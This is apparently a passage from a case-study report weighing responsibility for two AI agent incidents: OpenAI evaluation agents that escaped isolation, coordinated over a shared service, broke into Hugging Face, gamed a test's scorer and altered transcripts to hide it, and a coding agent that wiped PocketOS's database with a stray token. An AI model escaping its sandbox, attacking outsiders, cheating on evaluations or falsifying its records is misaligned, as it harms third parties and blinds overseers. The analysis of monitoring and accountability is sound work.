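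OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had run the test without the safeguards of its public products to find out the most the models could do. It also said that the models had been trying to steal the test's answers. The evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research later investigated, according to Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They concluded instead that the agents could already produce the answers by the time of the break-in, and that most of the agents' effort went into making the answers look honestly obtained to the automatic scorer. The agents were cheating either way, so the correction hardly affects who was responsible, but it shows that a company's first explanation can be provisional.

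The agents took a limited amount of private data. According to Harry Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before knowing its source, and the immediate consequences were limited.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: boundary, control points and time

OpenAI had drawn a boundary around each agent by giving it its own task and isolated virtual computer. But these computers shared an internal service, which the agents used to exchange messages. METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents that communicated this way, 700 of which took part in the attack. The system that broke into Hugging Face was effectively the whole group. Testing one agent at a time could have missed the danger, so the boundary has to include the group and the services it shared. A still wider boundary includes the researchers and the security team, and the controllers outside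 it are OpenAI's managers.

| Control point | Holder | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the models | OpenAI | Deliberately reduced for the test | Known |
| Isolation of the test | OpenAI | Agents got round it in May and again in July | Known |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI | It existed, but did not run on these tests | Known |
| Reason for not running it | OpenAI | The published accounts name no decision or person | Missing |
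| Passing on warnings | Several OpenAI teams | One team saw warning signs in late May; the leaders of the July response did not understand their significance | Known |
| Power to stop the tests | OpenAI | OpenAI started using it on 19 July | Known |
| Authority to stop them earlier | OpenAI | Probably unclear, since OpenAI has since written clearer rules about it | Inferred |
| Defence of Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | It detected and stopped the intrusion there, but could not stop the tests | Known |

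OpenAI had far more time to respond than PocketOS. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message channel and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. The security team opened an incident the next day and had the service rebuilt, which happened to delete the messages. The tests then resumed. The break-in began about six weeks after the first warning signs and six days after the security team started work.

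Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. Its disclosure, quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), described the model as "still not known". Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert at OpenAI went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

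Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Such a rule would not have helped PocketOS, where the harm took nine seconds. In OpenAI's case, it could have been enough to prevent the break-in if a monitor had been watching the tests and raised the alarm a few hours earlier.

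### What each view concludes

The verdicts in the table rest on the known and inferred findings, so a missing record could change some of them.

| View | PocketOS | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor view | The person using the agent is probably not responsible for failing to stop the deletion, unless Cursor showed the command and waited for approval | The researchers running the test got no alert, so they are probably not responsible for failing to stop the attack; staff who saw the signs in May must explain what they did about them |
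| Meaningful human control | Fails. Crane did not know what the token could do, so responsibility may trace to someone at Railway who did, or to nobody | Fails, because the agents did not respond to the reasons against attacking a stranger. Responsibility traces to whoever at OpenAI approved the test without monitoring |
| Responsibility gap | Plausible at first sight, since each firm knew only part of the danger | Weak, since OpenAI was testing the very ability that caused the harm |
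| Replies to the gap | Railway was careless about deletion and PocketOS somewhat careless about backups; the case against Cursor depends on its settings | OpenAI chose to run the test and could have monitored it |
| Liability law | Mostly a matter of contracts. PocketOS answers to its customers and may try to recover from Railway or Cursor | Civil claims and regulators would look to OpenAI; criminal hacking law may reach nobody |

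Railway seems to bear the largest share of responsibility for the PocketOS incident. It already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Abdelwahab writes that AI agents had been using its service "for a while", so it could have foreseen that an agent might delete the wrong thing. It also had a remedy, which it was already using elsewhere. PocketOS bears a smaller share. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so PocketOS could have known that it needed a recent copy somewhere else. It had less chance of learning what the token could do.

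The verdicts on PocketOS differ because each view is based on a different kind of control, and different firms held different kinds. The supervisor view focuses on the person at the keyboard, who was either Crane or someone who worked for PocketOS. Meaningful human control depends on who understood the danger, which points towards Railway. Legal responsibility depends on who promised what to whom, so a well-drafted contract may protect a firm even if it was careless.

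In the July incident, OpenAI had trained the models, built the test, reduced the safeguards and employed the people who could have stopped it. The views differ on which person was responsible, for example a researcher or the manager who approved the test. All of these people worked for OpenAI, so the views mostly agree that OpenAI should answer for the incident. Hugging Face's share of responsibility is small because it controlled only its own servers, stopped the intrusion there and had no say in the test.

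Even then, agreement about the company does not settle the legal consequences. Derek Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident. Ohm thinks the result would read like an indictment with a confession in it. The substitution helps show how serious the acts were, but it also adds a human who intended them, which the actual case lacks. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not rely on the main hacking law as it stands.

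Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident can say it didn't know its agents could do this. OpenAI may struggle to claim that July was the first time, because some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. Those staff did not necessarily know that agents would attack another company, but what they saw makes surprise a weaker excuse. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into these and other AI companies, and the FTC does not need to prove a crime.

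### Common mistakes in assessing such cases

Headlines such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, from a report by Midhat Fatimah (2026), describe an incident without explaining it. Fatimah quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, likewise attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". That explanation omits the token and the missing delay, without which the decision would have done little damage. Markus Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) points out that the agent never exceeded its access.

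Ignoring the agents' behaviour would be just as wrong. In the July incident, some agents noticed that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and carried on, while others in the same test refused to join in. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. It is therefore reasonable to ask the model developer why the agents did this, as long as that doesn't replace asking why they were able to.

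An assessor can also mistake the ability to stop a system for control over it. OpenAI could have ended its tests on any day in July, but this protected nobody until the company learned what was happening and began to end them. At PocketOS, Crane noticed the loss almost at once, but by then there was nothing left to stop.

Hindsight is harder to guard against, because the evidence may depend on it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But during its investigation, OpenAI had made its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The statement is therefore good evidence that a monitor can catch such an attack, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's July monitor would have. Similarly, the messages that agents left in May look ominous now, but the people who saw them did not know about Hugging Face.

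An assessor can limit this error by writing down what each person knew on each date and what they could have learned with ordinary effort. Some decisions look poor even by that standard. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not monitor a test of hacking ability in which it had deliberately reduced the safeguards. It could have seen at the time that this was the wrong test to leave out.

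Many people blame the person closest to an incident and look no further. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread that a user called sungkhum started on Railway's forum, one reply assured other customers that they would be fine as long as they didn't leave a key "in a random file like this guy did". Crane did leave the token in such a file, which was one cause of the loss. But Railway could protect all its customers with a single change, which it made within days. The forum advice works only if no customer ever misplaces a key. In the July case, the people closest to the incident were the researchers who restarted the tests after the repair. Before blaming them, an assessor would need to know whether anyone had told them what the other team saw in May.

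### Records that would settle the disputed facts

Accounts of the PocketOS incident disagree about how the agent got access to live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access", meaning access to the live system. The Freedom of the Press Foundation likewise attributes the loss partly to a decision to give it that access. Crane says the agent found a token that nobody had meant it to use. Deliberately giving an agent access is a different choice from leaving a token where it can find it, although both may be careless. The published accounts are not enough to establish which happened, but ordinary records could be.

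| Open question | Record that would answer it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did PocketOS give the agent access to live data? | The list of files and logins it had made available to the agent | PocketOS |
| Did anyone see or approve the command? | The log of the session, with times and approval settings | Cursor, PocketOS |
| Could Crane have chosen a token that was unable to delete data? | The token options and permissions on the day Crane created it | Railway |
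| What did the team that saw the signs in May report, and to whom? | Internal messages and incident reports | OpenAI |
| Who decided to run the tests without monitoring? | The approval for the tests | OpenAI |
| What exactly did OpenAI ask the agents to do? | The full prompt, which Forlini notes was not in its report | OpenAI |

The two questions about OpenAI's staff matter most for responsibility, and the outside investigation does not answer them. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the signs in May and the first security response on 5 July. Redwood also states that checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its work. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word for what its staff knew before the tests resumed.

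According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Srinivasan (2026) wants lawmakers to require that an agent's actions be traceable before courts have to improvise. The records of those actions must also be kept where the agent can't alter them. According to Forlini, the agents in the July incident altered transcripts of their own actions to hide their cheating, so an investigator who had only those transcripts could have blamed the wrong person.
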